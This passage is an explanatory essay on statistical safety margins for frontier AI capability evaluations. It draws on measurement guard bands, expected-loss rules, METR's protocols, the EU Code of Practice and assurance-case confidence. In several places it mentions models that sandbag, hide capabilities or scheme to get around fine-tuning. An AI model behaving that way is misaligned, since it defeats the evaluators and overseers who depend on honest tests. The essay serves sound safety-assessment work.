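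A developer can still keep the unknown quantity out of the probability calculation and show how the answer depends on it. If the developer fixes the elicitation gap at a stated value, only the sampling and scoring uncertainties remain, and they combine to 3.8 points. The 95% upper bound is then 43% for a gap of 8 points, 50% for a gap of 15 and 60% for a gap of 25. A regulator who distrusts the developer's view of attackers can use the bound for a different gap without redoing the statistics. Somebody still has to decide which gap to plan for, but the decision is visible, and someone other than the developer can make it.

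## How far below a danger threshold should a result lie?

Once someone has decided which elicitation gap to plan for, the developer still has to compare the result with a danger threshold. Inspectors face the same problem when they check a product against a legal limit. JCGM's 2012 companion to the GUM covers such checks, which it calls conformity assessment. One of its examples is a rule that industrial waste water may contain at most 10 nanograms of mercury per litre. If a laboratory measures 9.5 nanograms, somebody has to decide whether the factory complies.

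The 10 nanograms are the tolerance limit, the highest true value that the rule permits. An inspector sees only the measured value, so the inspector also needs an acceptance limit, the highest measured value that counts as a pass. The distance between the two limits is the guard band. A false acceptance occurs when the inspector accepts water that is over the tolerance limit, and a false rejection occurs when the inspector rejects water that is within it. JCGM calls the probabilities of these mistakes consumer's risk and producer's risk, after the people whom the mistakes often harm.

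| Conformity assessment | Capability evaluation |
|---|---|
| Tolerance limit | Danger threshold |
| Acceptance limit | Highest estimate at which the developer may treat the model as below the threshold |
| Guard band | Safety margin |
| False acceptance (consumer's risk) | Clearing a dangerous model |
| False rejection (producer's risk) | Restricting a harmless model |

The word "consumer" fits AI badly because most victims of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid would never have used the model, whereas someone who buys a faulty voltmeter chose to buy it.

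### A result of 37% and a threshold of 45%

The worked budget gave an estimate of 37% with a standard uncertainty of 6.3 points. Let the danger threshold be a true success rate of 45%. If the uncertainty is normally distributed,

probability that the model is below the threshold = Φ((T − y) / u)

The estimate y is 8 points below the threshold T. That gap is 1.27 times the estimate's standard uncertainty, u. The function Φ(z) gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above the mean. Φ(1.27) is about 90%, so the chance that the model is over the threshold is about 10%.

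Under the rule JCGM calls simple acceptance, an item passes if its measured value is within the tolerance limit, so this model would pass. The rule is also called shared risk, because producer and user agree to share the consequences of mistakes. It works well when the uncertainty is small, which users normally require. But for an estimate just under 45%, the chance of clearing a dangerous model is almost 50%.

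Guarded acceptance sets the acceptance limit below the threshold. To keep the chance of a wrong clearance to 5%, the estimate must be no higher than 45 − 1.645 × 6.3, or 34.6%. The model's best estimate of 37% is below the 45% threshold but above this limit, so the model fails. Comparing its 95% upper bound of 47% with the threshold gives the same result. ISO 14253-1, an international standard for checking manufactured parts, uses a default guard band of two standard uncertainties, which limits the chance of wrongly accepting a part to 2.3%.

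| Rule | Highest acceptable estimate | Does 37% pass? | Chance that a model with a true rate of 30% fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 45.0% | Yes | 1% |
| At most a 10% chance of being over | 36.9% | No, narrowly | 14% |
| At most 5% | 34.6% | No | 23% |
| Guard band of two standard uncertainties (2.3%) | 32.4% | No | 35% |
| At most 0.1% | 25.5% | No | 76% |

The last column shows that a cautious rule can restrict a model whose true rate is below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 30% is 15 percentage points below it, yet the strictest rule would restrict that model about three times in four.

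A guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit. JCGM gives the example of police who measure speed with a radar whose standard uncertainty is 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, they should issue a ticket only when the radar reads about 107 km/h or more. This margin protects the driver, because the police have to prove the offence. Similarly, a regulator who had to prove with 95% confidence that a model was over the 45% threshold would need an estimate above 55%. Between about 35% and 55%, neither the developer nor the regulator can prove its case, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. In a safety case the developer has it, so guarded acceptance is the natural rule.

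### What would let the model pass

A developer who narrowly fails can try to measure more precisely. In an example protocol for testing whether models can do harm autonomously, METR (2024) considers a safety case that requires 95% confidence. If the confidence interval includes the threshold after one run of each task, the evaluators should either rerun all the tasks until the interval is below the threshold or treat the model as above it. Evaluators who keep running must correct for the repeated checks, as in a sequential test.

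In the worked budget, even unlimited attempts at the same 100 tasks would raise the highest acceptable estimate only from 34.6% to 34.9%. Using four times as many tasks would raise it to 35.9%. Halving the uncertainty of the elicitation correction would raise it to 37.5%, so the model would pass if its estimate stayed at 37%.

The developer could also use earlier knowledge. JCGM's formulas start from what people believed before the measurement and update it with the result, although its simpler examples assume that people knew very little. If trends in earlier models had suggested a success rate of 30%, with an uncertainty of 8 points, combining that forecast with the measurement would give an estimate of 34.3%, with an uncertainty of 4.9 points. The chance of being over the threshold would fall from 10% to about 1.5%. METR reasoned somewhat like this, without the arithmetic, when it relied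 on the long-term trend to judge GPT-5.6 Sol. However, a forecast based on a trend doesn't allow for sudden jumps, which are among the things a test for dangerous capabilities should catch. A safety case that uses one should therefore also report the result without it.

If the threshold is itself uncertain, the developer's result must lie further below it. JCGM treats the tolerance limit as a fixed constant, which is reasonable when a law sets it at 10 nanograms. In the cyber template, however, the pass mark is based on uncertain human baselines. If the 45% pass mark has a standard uncertainty of 5 percentage points, the chance that the model is over the threshold rises from 10% to 16%, and the highest acceptable estimate under the 5% rule falls to 31.8%.

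How often a rule gives a wrong result also depends on how many of the models tested are near the threshold. JCGM points out that inspectors have few chances to make mistakes if a factory rarely makes items near the limit. Frontier developers can't rely on this, because they keep trying to build more capable models and will sooner or later produce one near the threshold.

### Weighing a wrong clearance against a needless restriction

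The 5% limit does not follow from the statistics. JCGM describes the choice of tolerance and acceptance limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences. It adds that someone who wants to minimise cost can calculate the limits directly if they have a suitable economic model.

The simplest such model needs three numbers. Let p be the chance that the model is over the threshold, H the harm of clearing it if it is, and C the cost of restricting it if it is not. Clearing the model has an expected loss of pH, and restricting it has an expected loss of (1 − p)C. The developer should restrict the model if

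pH > (1 − p)C, or equivalently H/C > (1 − p)/p

If p is 10%, the right-hand side is 9. The developer should restrict the model if wrongly clearing it would do more than nine times as much harm as needlessly restricting it.

The same formula shows the ratio of harms that a given rule implies. A 5% limit is right if a wrong clearance does 19 times as much harm as delaying or restricting a release. A guard band of two standard uncertainties is right if the ratio is about 43, and a 0.1% limit if it is 999. A developer who picks 95% confidence because it is customary has therefore assumed a ratio of 19, perhaps without noticing. That may be much too low when the harm is a successful attack on critical infrastructure.

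Few people would be confident about the right number, partly because there is little data on harm that can be linked directly to AI (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*). Biological weapons are a partial exception, since the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk. Murray and colleagues propose estimating harm from its parts. For cyberattacks, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each part, for attackers with and without help from AI, and a Monte Carlo simulation combines them. The method could supply a figure for H in dollars, with an explicit uncertainty. That figure would still be an average of expert opinion, and the paper does not claim that the method works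 for diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market.

Very large values of H make the decision depend on the far tail of the uncertainty distribution. In the worked budget, the chance of being over the threshold is 10% with a normal distribution and 15% with an exponential distribution for the elicitation gap. That difference lowers the break-even ratio from about 9 to between 5 and 6, which might not change the decision. But if the harm is 999 times the cost, a model can pass with an estimate of up to 25.5% under the normal distribution, while under the exponential one it would fail even if it had solved none of the tasks. This assumes that the gap has the same distribution, in percentage points, at low scores. Elicitation experiments can't tell the two distributions apart that far into the tail.

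Treating a catastrophe as infinitely bad does not help either, because the chance of being over the threshold is never exactly zero and the rule would restrict every model. If the developer does the calculation, it has the motive and the means to keep the ratio low, because it bears much of C and a small part of H and knows more about C than anyone else. The calculation also assumes that harm appears suddenly at the threshold, so it treats true rates of 46% and 90% as equally bad. A fuller version would let the harm rise with capability and average it over the whole distribution.

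Some industries limit the risk itself instead of setting a ratio. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator, which requires failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. As an example for AI, METR's protocol suggests that each laboratory should impose less than a 1% risk of catastrophe over its lifetime, which may mean less than 0.1% from the next few increases in scale. Because these limits apply to catastrophe and not to crossing a capability threshold, a developer also needs to estimate how likely a model over the threshold is to cause a catastrophe. If that chance were 1%, a 10% chance of being over the threshold would amount to a 0.1% risk. Estimating that chance is difficult, as is choosing a ratio.

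A developer can also delay the choice between clearing and restricting, and test again. If p is 10% and H is well above 9C, restricting is better than clearing and has an expected loss of 0.9C. A further evaluation that settled the question would remove that expected loss, so it would be worth almost as much as avoiding a needless restriction.

METR recommends very conservative thresholds for the first evaluation, because its test is uncertain and a developer can pause to gather more information. If a model crosses one, the developer should often delay and run better, more targeted tests before paying for expensive safeguards. This fits the expected-loss rule, because a short delay makes C small, which justifies a wide margin. A developer under commercial pressure could design the new tests to give the result it wants, so METR also asks for independent experts to scrutinise them.

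### A second margin for what happens before the next test

The margins so far allow for errors in measuring the model's current capabilities, but a model can also become more capable after the test. METR (2024) suggests a safety margin for this, since the developer may improve the model before the next round of evaluation, or malicious or reckless outsiders may do so, particularly if they steal the weights. METR ran its GPT-4 elicitation experiments to roughly estimate how large the margin should be.

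A developer can separate the margin from the elicitation correction by using the protocol's test of adequate elicitation, which is whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the model's performance on the test tasks. If so, the evaluators have not finished measuring the present model, and the shortfall belongs in the correction or its uncertainty. Improvements that take longer, or that depend on methods not yet available, belong in the margin for growth. Without this boundary, the developer could count the same gain twice in a safety case, or leave it out because the team estimating the correction and the team setting the margin each thought the other had included it.

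In the worked example, if the next evaluation is six months away and, based on experience, the success rate is expected to rise by 6 points in that time, give or take 3, the projected rate is 43%. The uncertainty is √(6.3² + 3²), or 7.0 points, so the model has a 39% chance of being over the threshold by the next test. To keep that chance to 5%, today's estimate could be no higher than 27.5%. That is 17.5 points below the threshold, with 6 points for expected growth and 11.5 for uncertainty.

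Better elicitation experiments would shrink the 11.5-point part of the margin but not the 6 points of expected growth. Testing every two months would cut that growth to about 2 points, if progress is steady, and raise the highest acceptable estimate to 32.5%. Neither change helps once the weights are public or stolen, because the margin must then cover everything people might do with the copies for as long as they remain useful.

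The right margin therefore depends on what the developer wants to do. METR's protocol sets separate thresholds for possessing a model's weights, using the model internally, deploying it, and building an improved version, such as one with four times the effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms). The developer first adjusts the measured score for whatever could happen if it takes the action, then compares the adjusted score with the threshold. Before scaling up, the developer has to judge whether it will be safe to hold the weights of the larger model, which does not exist yet.

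METR needed a score on which such margins would mean the same thing at every level of ability. It sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. The first covers 1 to 4 minutes, and each later level covers times four times as long, up to 64 to 256 hours. The evaluators average the success rates within each level and add up the averages to get L. They then convert it to a length of time in hours:

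H = 4^L / 60

Here H is a time horizon, not the harm in the expected-loss rule. A model with success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels, and zero on the last two, has an L of 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. On this scale, every margin of one level is a fourfold increase in task length.

METR had no overall mapping from scores to safeguards that it felt it could defend. It offered only a "very conservative" bound of a 1-hour horizon, below which none of the four actions seemed likely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours by METR's later method, which fits a curve instead of adding up levels, so the bound is now of little use for frontier models. The adjustments are also rough. METR's *Resources*, an overview of the same material, calls the protocol an early working draft. It warns that the elicitation method may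 understate a model's ability if evaluators miss failures that are easy to fix, or overstate it if they wrongly excuse failures as spurious.

### What the EU Code requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers the most advanced models, requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. Signatories must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin".

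The Code requires this one margin to cover three things. The first is change in the sources of risk, such as improvements in capability after the assessment. The second is uncertainty in the assessment itself, including under-elicitation and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. The third is the possibility that people will circumvent or switch off safeguards. Signatories must therefore allow for both capability growth and measurement error, but they do not have to state the two margins separately.

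The Code requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk but sets no size, confidence level or formula for it. Companies may express risk estimates as numbers, ranges or words such as "moderate" and "critical". A company that rates a risk as "moderate" can say that it has allowed for error, but a reader can't check whether the allowance was large enough. The Code's reference to historical accuracy is more promising, since a company could satisfy it by reporting how often its earlier upper bounds were too low.

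The Code is more specific about elicitation. Evaluators must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the risk scenario, and the tools and scaffolds people are expected to use with the model. The quantity being measured is therefore the capability a specified actor could reach. Evaluators must also use state-of-the-art methods to minimise the risk of under-elicitation and sandbagging.

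Each company must send the European Commission's AI Office a report that justifies its decision and describes the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model's capabilities have not changed. It must also update the report if something undermines the justification, such as a larger computation budget for running the model. A margin for six months of growth, like the one in the invented example, would fit this schedule. Signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which the European Commission says is meant to help them apply the Code coherently. The taskforce would be a natural place to agree on a common confidence level or a shared format for reporting margins.

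### What developers state

According to Murray and colleagues, the safety frameworks of frontier developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, set thresholds for capabilities, attach safeguards to each threshold and run evaluations to see where a model stands, but they do not set thresholds for the risk itself. A reader cannot work out from a capability threshold alone how much harm to expect from a model that crosses it, and so has no value for H to use in setting the size of a margin.

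OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6 Astra show how a developer can act on an uncertain result without a numerical rule. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities, and in September it designated the model as Critical. The August wording follows the logic of guarded acceptance, in that doubt about the result counted against the model, but it is a judgement without an error estimate. "Cannot rule out" could describe a model with a 1% chance of being over the threshold, the invented model with its 10% chance, or a model with a 40% chance. Under the expected-loss rule, a developer would restrict these models at ratios of 99, 9 and 1.5 respectively.

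Outside evaluators do not always supply the missing number. METR, for example, did not assess Claude Opus 5.5 against Anthropic's thresholds. If a threshold is defined in words, such as significant help to a well-resourced attacker, a developer would have to choose a measurable quantity and a value that corresponds to the words before it could calculate the chance of being over the threshold. Until then, it can still publish its best estimate on each test, the uncertainty, the margin it applied and the result that would have changed its decision.

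## How sure can a whole safety case be?

A result with a stated margin supports a safety case only if the argument around it holds. The invented model in the previous section had a 10% chance of being over the danger threshold. That figure depends on the assumptions that the exercises represent real attacks, that nobody overlooked a fault in the scaffold, and that the danger begins at 45%. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, separate uncertainty about how a system will behave from uncertainty about the assessment itself, and argue that engineers have neglected the second kind.

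*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, gives a simple example. If safety software handles 4,602 test demands (occasions on which it has to act) without failing, an engineer can be 99% confident that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. But this assumes that the test demands resemble real ones and that somebody would have noticed any failure. Doubt about either assumption lowers the confidence, and the test results can't show by how much.

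### Ten claims at 95%

Most safety cases need many claims to all be true. If a case needs ten independent claims, and the developer has 95% confidence in each, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. To have 95% confidence in all ten, the developer would need about 99.5% confidence in each.

The claims in a real case are rarely independent, because one bad scaffold could make several of them false at once. The table shows how much this dependence matters when each claim still has a 5% chance of being false.

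| How the claims fail | Chance that all ten are true |
|---|---|
| Never two at once | 50% |
| Independently | 60% |
| A shared cause supplies 4 of the 5 points of doubt about each claim | 86% |
| Always together | 95% |

The first row is the worst case, in which the ten doubts add up. A developer who knows nothing about how the claims are related can promise only a 50% chance that all ten hold. These percentages are lower limits on the chance that the model is safe, because it may still be safe when a claim fails. For example, a badly chosen set of exercises doesn't make a weak model dangerous.

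Shared causes have the opposite effect, lowering overall confidence, when a developer has two separate arguments and either would be enough. Bloomfield and colleagues call these arguments "legs". Suppose that capability tests and a trial with human volunteers each justify the inability claim with 80% confidence. If they fail independently, both fail 4% of the time, which leaves 96% confidence. If half the doubt about each comes from poor elicitation that would undermine both, they both fail about 11% of the time, which leaves 89% confidence.

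Another way to gain confidence is to make a weaker claim. In the early 1990s, the designers of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the UK needed its protection software to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues recount that nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. The regulators accepted the weaker claim, and extensive testing later supported it. An AI developer could likewise be more confident in a claim that sets a higher limit on a model's success rate, but this helps only if safeguards can handle the additional capability that the higher limit allows.

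### Assurance 2.0 and the cyber template

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to measure confidence in the cyber inability argument. They used Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building and checking safety cases.

The method has three stages. The developer first builds a positive case, in which every deductive step is logically valid and the evidence is strong enough to treat the lowest claims as true. The developer states any hidden assumption as an explicit side-claim. Critics then look for defeaters. To raise one, a critic may offer evidence that a claim is false, question the quality of the evidence for it, or accept the evidence but deny that the claim follows. Finally, the developer lists the remaining doubts and decides whether the risk from them is acceptable.

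Until someone refutes a defeater, or changes the system or the argument to deal with it, the claim it attacks counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the top-level claim. Barrett and colleagues want people outside the developer to help search for defeaters, because a team that writes a safety case has a motive to find its own system safe. They cite a missile defence system whose outside reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch.

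Assurance 2.0 also asks how much each piece of evidence adds. If E₁ is the evidence already in hand and E₂ is a new result, confidence in the claim C grows by the factor

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

Suppose a developer is 80% confident that a model lacks a capability, and a second test would come out clean 90% of the time if the model does lack it. If the test would also come out clean 30% of the time for a model that has the capability, a clean result raises the developer's confidence to 92%. If the second test uses the same weak scaffold as the first and would come out clean 80% of the time for a model that has the capability, a clean result raises the confidence only to 82%.

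Barrett and colleagues calculated overall confidence for a small part of the case. The template leaves novel attacks to monitoring after release, so they added a claim that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. They gave every component an invented probability. One side-claim in the table, for example, is that a test of the shutdown procedure represents real conditions.

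| Component | Claim, given its evidence | Side-claim | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revise the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Take the model offline within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| No delay between these steps | | 80% | 80% |

Multiplying the last column gives 17%, which assumes independence. The alternative, which Assurance 2.0 calls the sum of doubts, adds up the seven doubts. They come to 150%, so the guaranteed confidence is zero. (Barrett and colleagues say that the sum is exact for independent doubts, but it is exact only if no two claims can fail together. As a lower limit it holds however the claims are related.)

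The inputs are invented, so the 17% does not describe a real system. The confidence required in each part is more informative: by either method, 95% confidence in this fragment would require about 99.3% in each of its seven parts. The fragment is only a small piece of the full case.

### Where the probabilities come from

To get less arbitrary numbers, Barrett and colleagues used OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini to simulate a panel of 50 experts, each with a role such as economist or policy analyst. The simulated experts estimated a probability, saw a summary of the panel's answers and revised their own, for up to five rounds. For seven of the template's eight defeaters, the panel estimated a probability between 62% and 73% that the defeater holds. The highest estimate was for the defeater that attackers' private data would undermine the evaluation. The panel gave 19% to the eighth defeater,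 that models scheme and get around fine-tuning.

If the defeaters were independent, these figures would leave a chance of about 1 in 4,000 that none of them holds. That is too low for a finished case, since Barrett and colleagues expect developers to deal with most of the defeaters. Across ten repetitions of the exercise, the standard deviation was only 4 to 7 points, which they count as a strength. But this small spread makes the figures look more reliable than they are, because it measures only random error. All 50 experts were copies of one model, so any errors in its knowledge of cyberattacks affect every answer.

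Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and by their measure it was better calibrated than the site's forecasters. Those questions had clear yes-or-no outcomes, but a defeater such as "aggregated scores miss real capabilities" has no agreed outcome to check a forecast against.

The arithmetic also penalises thoroughness. Every assumption that a developer writes down adds some doubt, so a careful case with 50 explicit claims scores lower than a vague one with five. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this by hand, but the correction is a judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the absolute values have little significance and recommend using them for comparisons. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom only one had a positive view of numerical confidence and 13 had a negative one.

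The numbers seem most useful for comparisons. One defeater against the seven-day claim is that novel attacks have gone undetected for weeks, and another is that managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. Under the invented inputs, refuting the detection defeater raises confidence from 17% to 25%, while refuting the shutdown defeater raises it only to 20%. A team with time for one investigation would choose detection, and moderate errors in the inputs would not change that choice.

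### Errors that nobody has recognised

Critics can raise only the defeaters they think of. JCGM acknowledges the same limit in measurement, where a small stated uncertainty does not guarantee a small error because someone may have overlooked a systematic effect. For example, an otherwise faultless uncertainty budget would have left out the truncation bug in the capture-the-flag exercises.

Reliability engineers have proposed treating the whole argument as something that may fail. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, put a limit on the risk of a new system with the formula

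overall risk = confidence × risk if the argument holds + doubt × risk if it fails

In their example, engineers are 99% confident that an aircraft's chance of a catastrophic failure is at most 1 in a billion per flight. If they are wrong, the chance is at most 1 in 1,000. The formula gives about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Bishop and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where assessments proved badly wrong.

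The same formula works for a danger threshold. Suppose a model passes a rule that allows a 5% chance of being over the threshold. The developer has 80% confidence in the argument behind that 5%, and thinks that if the argument is wrong, the model has a 50% chance of being over. The overall chance is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50%, or 14%. More testing might cut the 5% to 1%, but the total would still be about 11%. Halving the doubt about the argument instead, from 20% to 10%, would lower the total to 9.5%.

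A developer who cannot put an upper limit on the risk if the safety argument fails has to assume that the risk in that case is 100%. The developer then needs extremely high confidence in the argument. Bishop and colleagues calculate that an expert would need 99.91% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 to use 1 in 1,000 as a conservative estimate of that rate.

Experts can underestimate how much a small doubt matters. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 specialists to judge a safety system. Three gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it would fail on fewer than 1 in 100 demands, yet their judgements implied an average failure rate of about 1 in 100, because the remaining 10% of the probability was on much higher rates.

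### What failure-free operation adds

Once a system is in use, each demand without an accident makes high failure rates less likely. Bishop and colleagues start with 80% confidence that a system fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands. They then make the most pessimistic assumption that fits this belief and the record so far, placing 80% of the probability at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 20% at whichever failure rate makes the expected risk highest.

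After 1,000 demands without an accident, that worst rate is about 1 in 930. A system that bad would survive 1,000 demands about a third of the time, so the record shrinks the doubt from 20% to about 8%. The expected failure rate is then

8% × (1 in 930) + 92% × (1 in 100,000)

or just under 1 in 10,000. It therefore takes 1,000 accident-free demands to believe a rate ten times worse than the original claim. The same calculation gives the other rows here.

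| Demands without an accident | Worst-case expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 5 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,600 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 54,000 |

A stronger claim would hardly have helped. If the engineers had claimed 1 in a billion with the same 80% confidence, the figure after 1,000 demands would be about 1 in 11,800.

An AI developer can rarely collect such a record for catastrophic misuse. A demand here is a serious attempt to use the model for, say, an attack on a power grid, so millions of ordinary conversations don't count. At five serious attempts a year, collecting 1,000 would take 200 years, and developers replace their models within months. The calculation also requires that past demands represent future ones and that somebody notices every failure. But attackers improve their methods and hide their work, and a victim may never learn that a model was involved.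 The first observed failure could also be the catastrophe that the safety case was supposed to rule out.

Other industries count near misses as well as accidents, and introduce new systems in small numbers. An AI developer could do the same by releasing a model to a few customers first and recording failed or minor attacks. This would give evidence about common kinds of misuse fairly quickly, but much less evidence about a well-funded group that makes one attempt.

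### The case against upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that the problem arises before any of this arithmetic, in the evaluations themselves. Like Grey and Segerie, they hold that a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited all of a model's abilities, and a model might pick up the missing part of a dangerous skill from material in its prompt. Barnett and Thiergart call these limits fundamental to any method that infers capability from observed behaviour, so more thorough testing would not remove them.

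Their best example is a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one class of software flaws in it. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% with one attempt per flaw, and all of them when allowed several attempts.

Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception in principle for misuse, where evaluators only have to elicit a model's abilities better than attackers can, as in Clymer's human-bounding elicitation. The exception requires the developer to keep the weights from being stolen. The exception is plausible for amateur attackers but doubtful for states, and Barnett and Thiergart thought that evaluations in 2024 did not meet the standard. They see no such exception for a model that acts on its own, since it might use abilities that no human evaluator managed to elicit.

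A companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), asks regulators to make developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend them before outside experts. Evaluations of an existing model rest on three assumptions: that evaluators have considered every relevant threat, that a model which fails the proxy tasks would also fail to cause the real harm, and that elicitation was adequate. Forecasts about future models need seven more, such as that warning signs will appear well before the dangerous capability does. If the developer cannot justify the assumptions, development should halt. If the ten assumptions were independent, a developer with 95% confidence in each would again have only 60% confidence that all of them hold. They are not fully independent, however, because three of the seven largely repeat the first three.

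### Does a probability distribution answer it?

A safety case doesn't need proof. No measurement excludes every possible error, and JCGM's method isn't meant to. The developer needs a justified probability distribution for the model's capability, so that a regulator can see how much of it lies above the threshold. Barnett and Thiergart's own test for high-risk systems is also probabilistic, since it requires the assumptions to hold "with very high probability". The lack of a certain upper bound is therefore no objection by itself, but someone must be able to justify the distribution.

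The worked budget can be tested on GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 5% at first and 71% later. If an evaluator had added the budget's elicitation correction of 8 points, with a standard uncertainty of 5 points, to the first score, the estimate would have been 13%, with a 95% upper bound of about 21%. The later score was more than 11 standard uncertainties above that estimate, which is practically impossible under a normal distribution. Barnett and Thiergart picked a striking case, and a careful evaluator would use a larger correction for a test with a poor scaffold. Still, the bound failed because it was based on ordinary elicitation gaps, and this one was far larger.

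A developer could do better with a record of how often earlier upper bounds on capability failed once other people had worked on the same models. Such a record is feasible for a model with secure weights and attackers of limited means. If 59 independent bounds all held, the developer could say with 95% confidence that bounds of this kind fail less than 5% of the time. The reply could succeed in that setting once somebody has kept the record.

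Such a record is not enough to meet the strictest rules. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would take 2,995 bounds without a failure, and developers replace their models every few months and test them with similar methods. The record also does not transfer to a model whose weights are public, or to one that may hide what it can do, because the failures that matter would come from methods or abilities that nobody had seen when the record was made. In those cases the developer can still write down a distribution, but it expresses an opinion that the evidence barely constrains.

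In practice, the two sides then reach similar decisions. A regulator who takes the doubt seriously will find that it dominates the overall risk, and a model that could cause a catastrophe will fail a strict rule. Barnett and Thiergart would reach a similar result by halting development. They also ask for red lines (capability levels at which development stops) much more cautious than reliable evaluations would require, which amounts to a very wide guard band. The probabilistic approach is more permissive when the possible harm is limited or the model is far below the threshold. It also makes the regulator state how much doubt is too much, which the phrase "inadequately justified" does not specify.

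### What the decision-maker has to understand

The person approving a release also needs to know which doubts a stated confidence leaves out. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes that decision-makers sign a statement of their understanding, including a list of what they do not grasp. For each item, they record how well they grasp it and whether the decision depends on it. They can leave a gap alone if the decision does not depend on it. Otherwise, they must learn more, explain why they trust someone else's judgement, or decline to decide.

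For the worked budget, an executive would need to know that the 8-point elicitation correction comes from earlier models, and be able to say what the decision would be if the correction were 25 points. They could safely ignore how a Monte Carlo simulation draws its numbers.

The proposal includes tests of this kind, such as asking the decision-maker to predict how the case would change if one piece of evidence weakened, or to find the flaw in a plausible argument written by an AI. The researchers also warn about safety cases that seem coherent only because somebody left out facts that didn't fit. This is a sensible precaution, since a polished argument can hide errors from its readers. But the researchers had not tried the tests on decision-makers, so nobody yet knows whether an executive who passed would be any better at spotting an elicitation correction that was too small.
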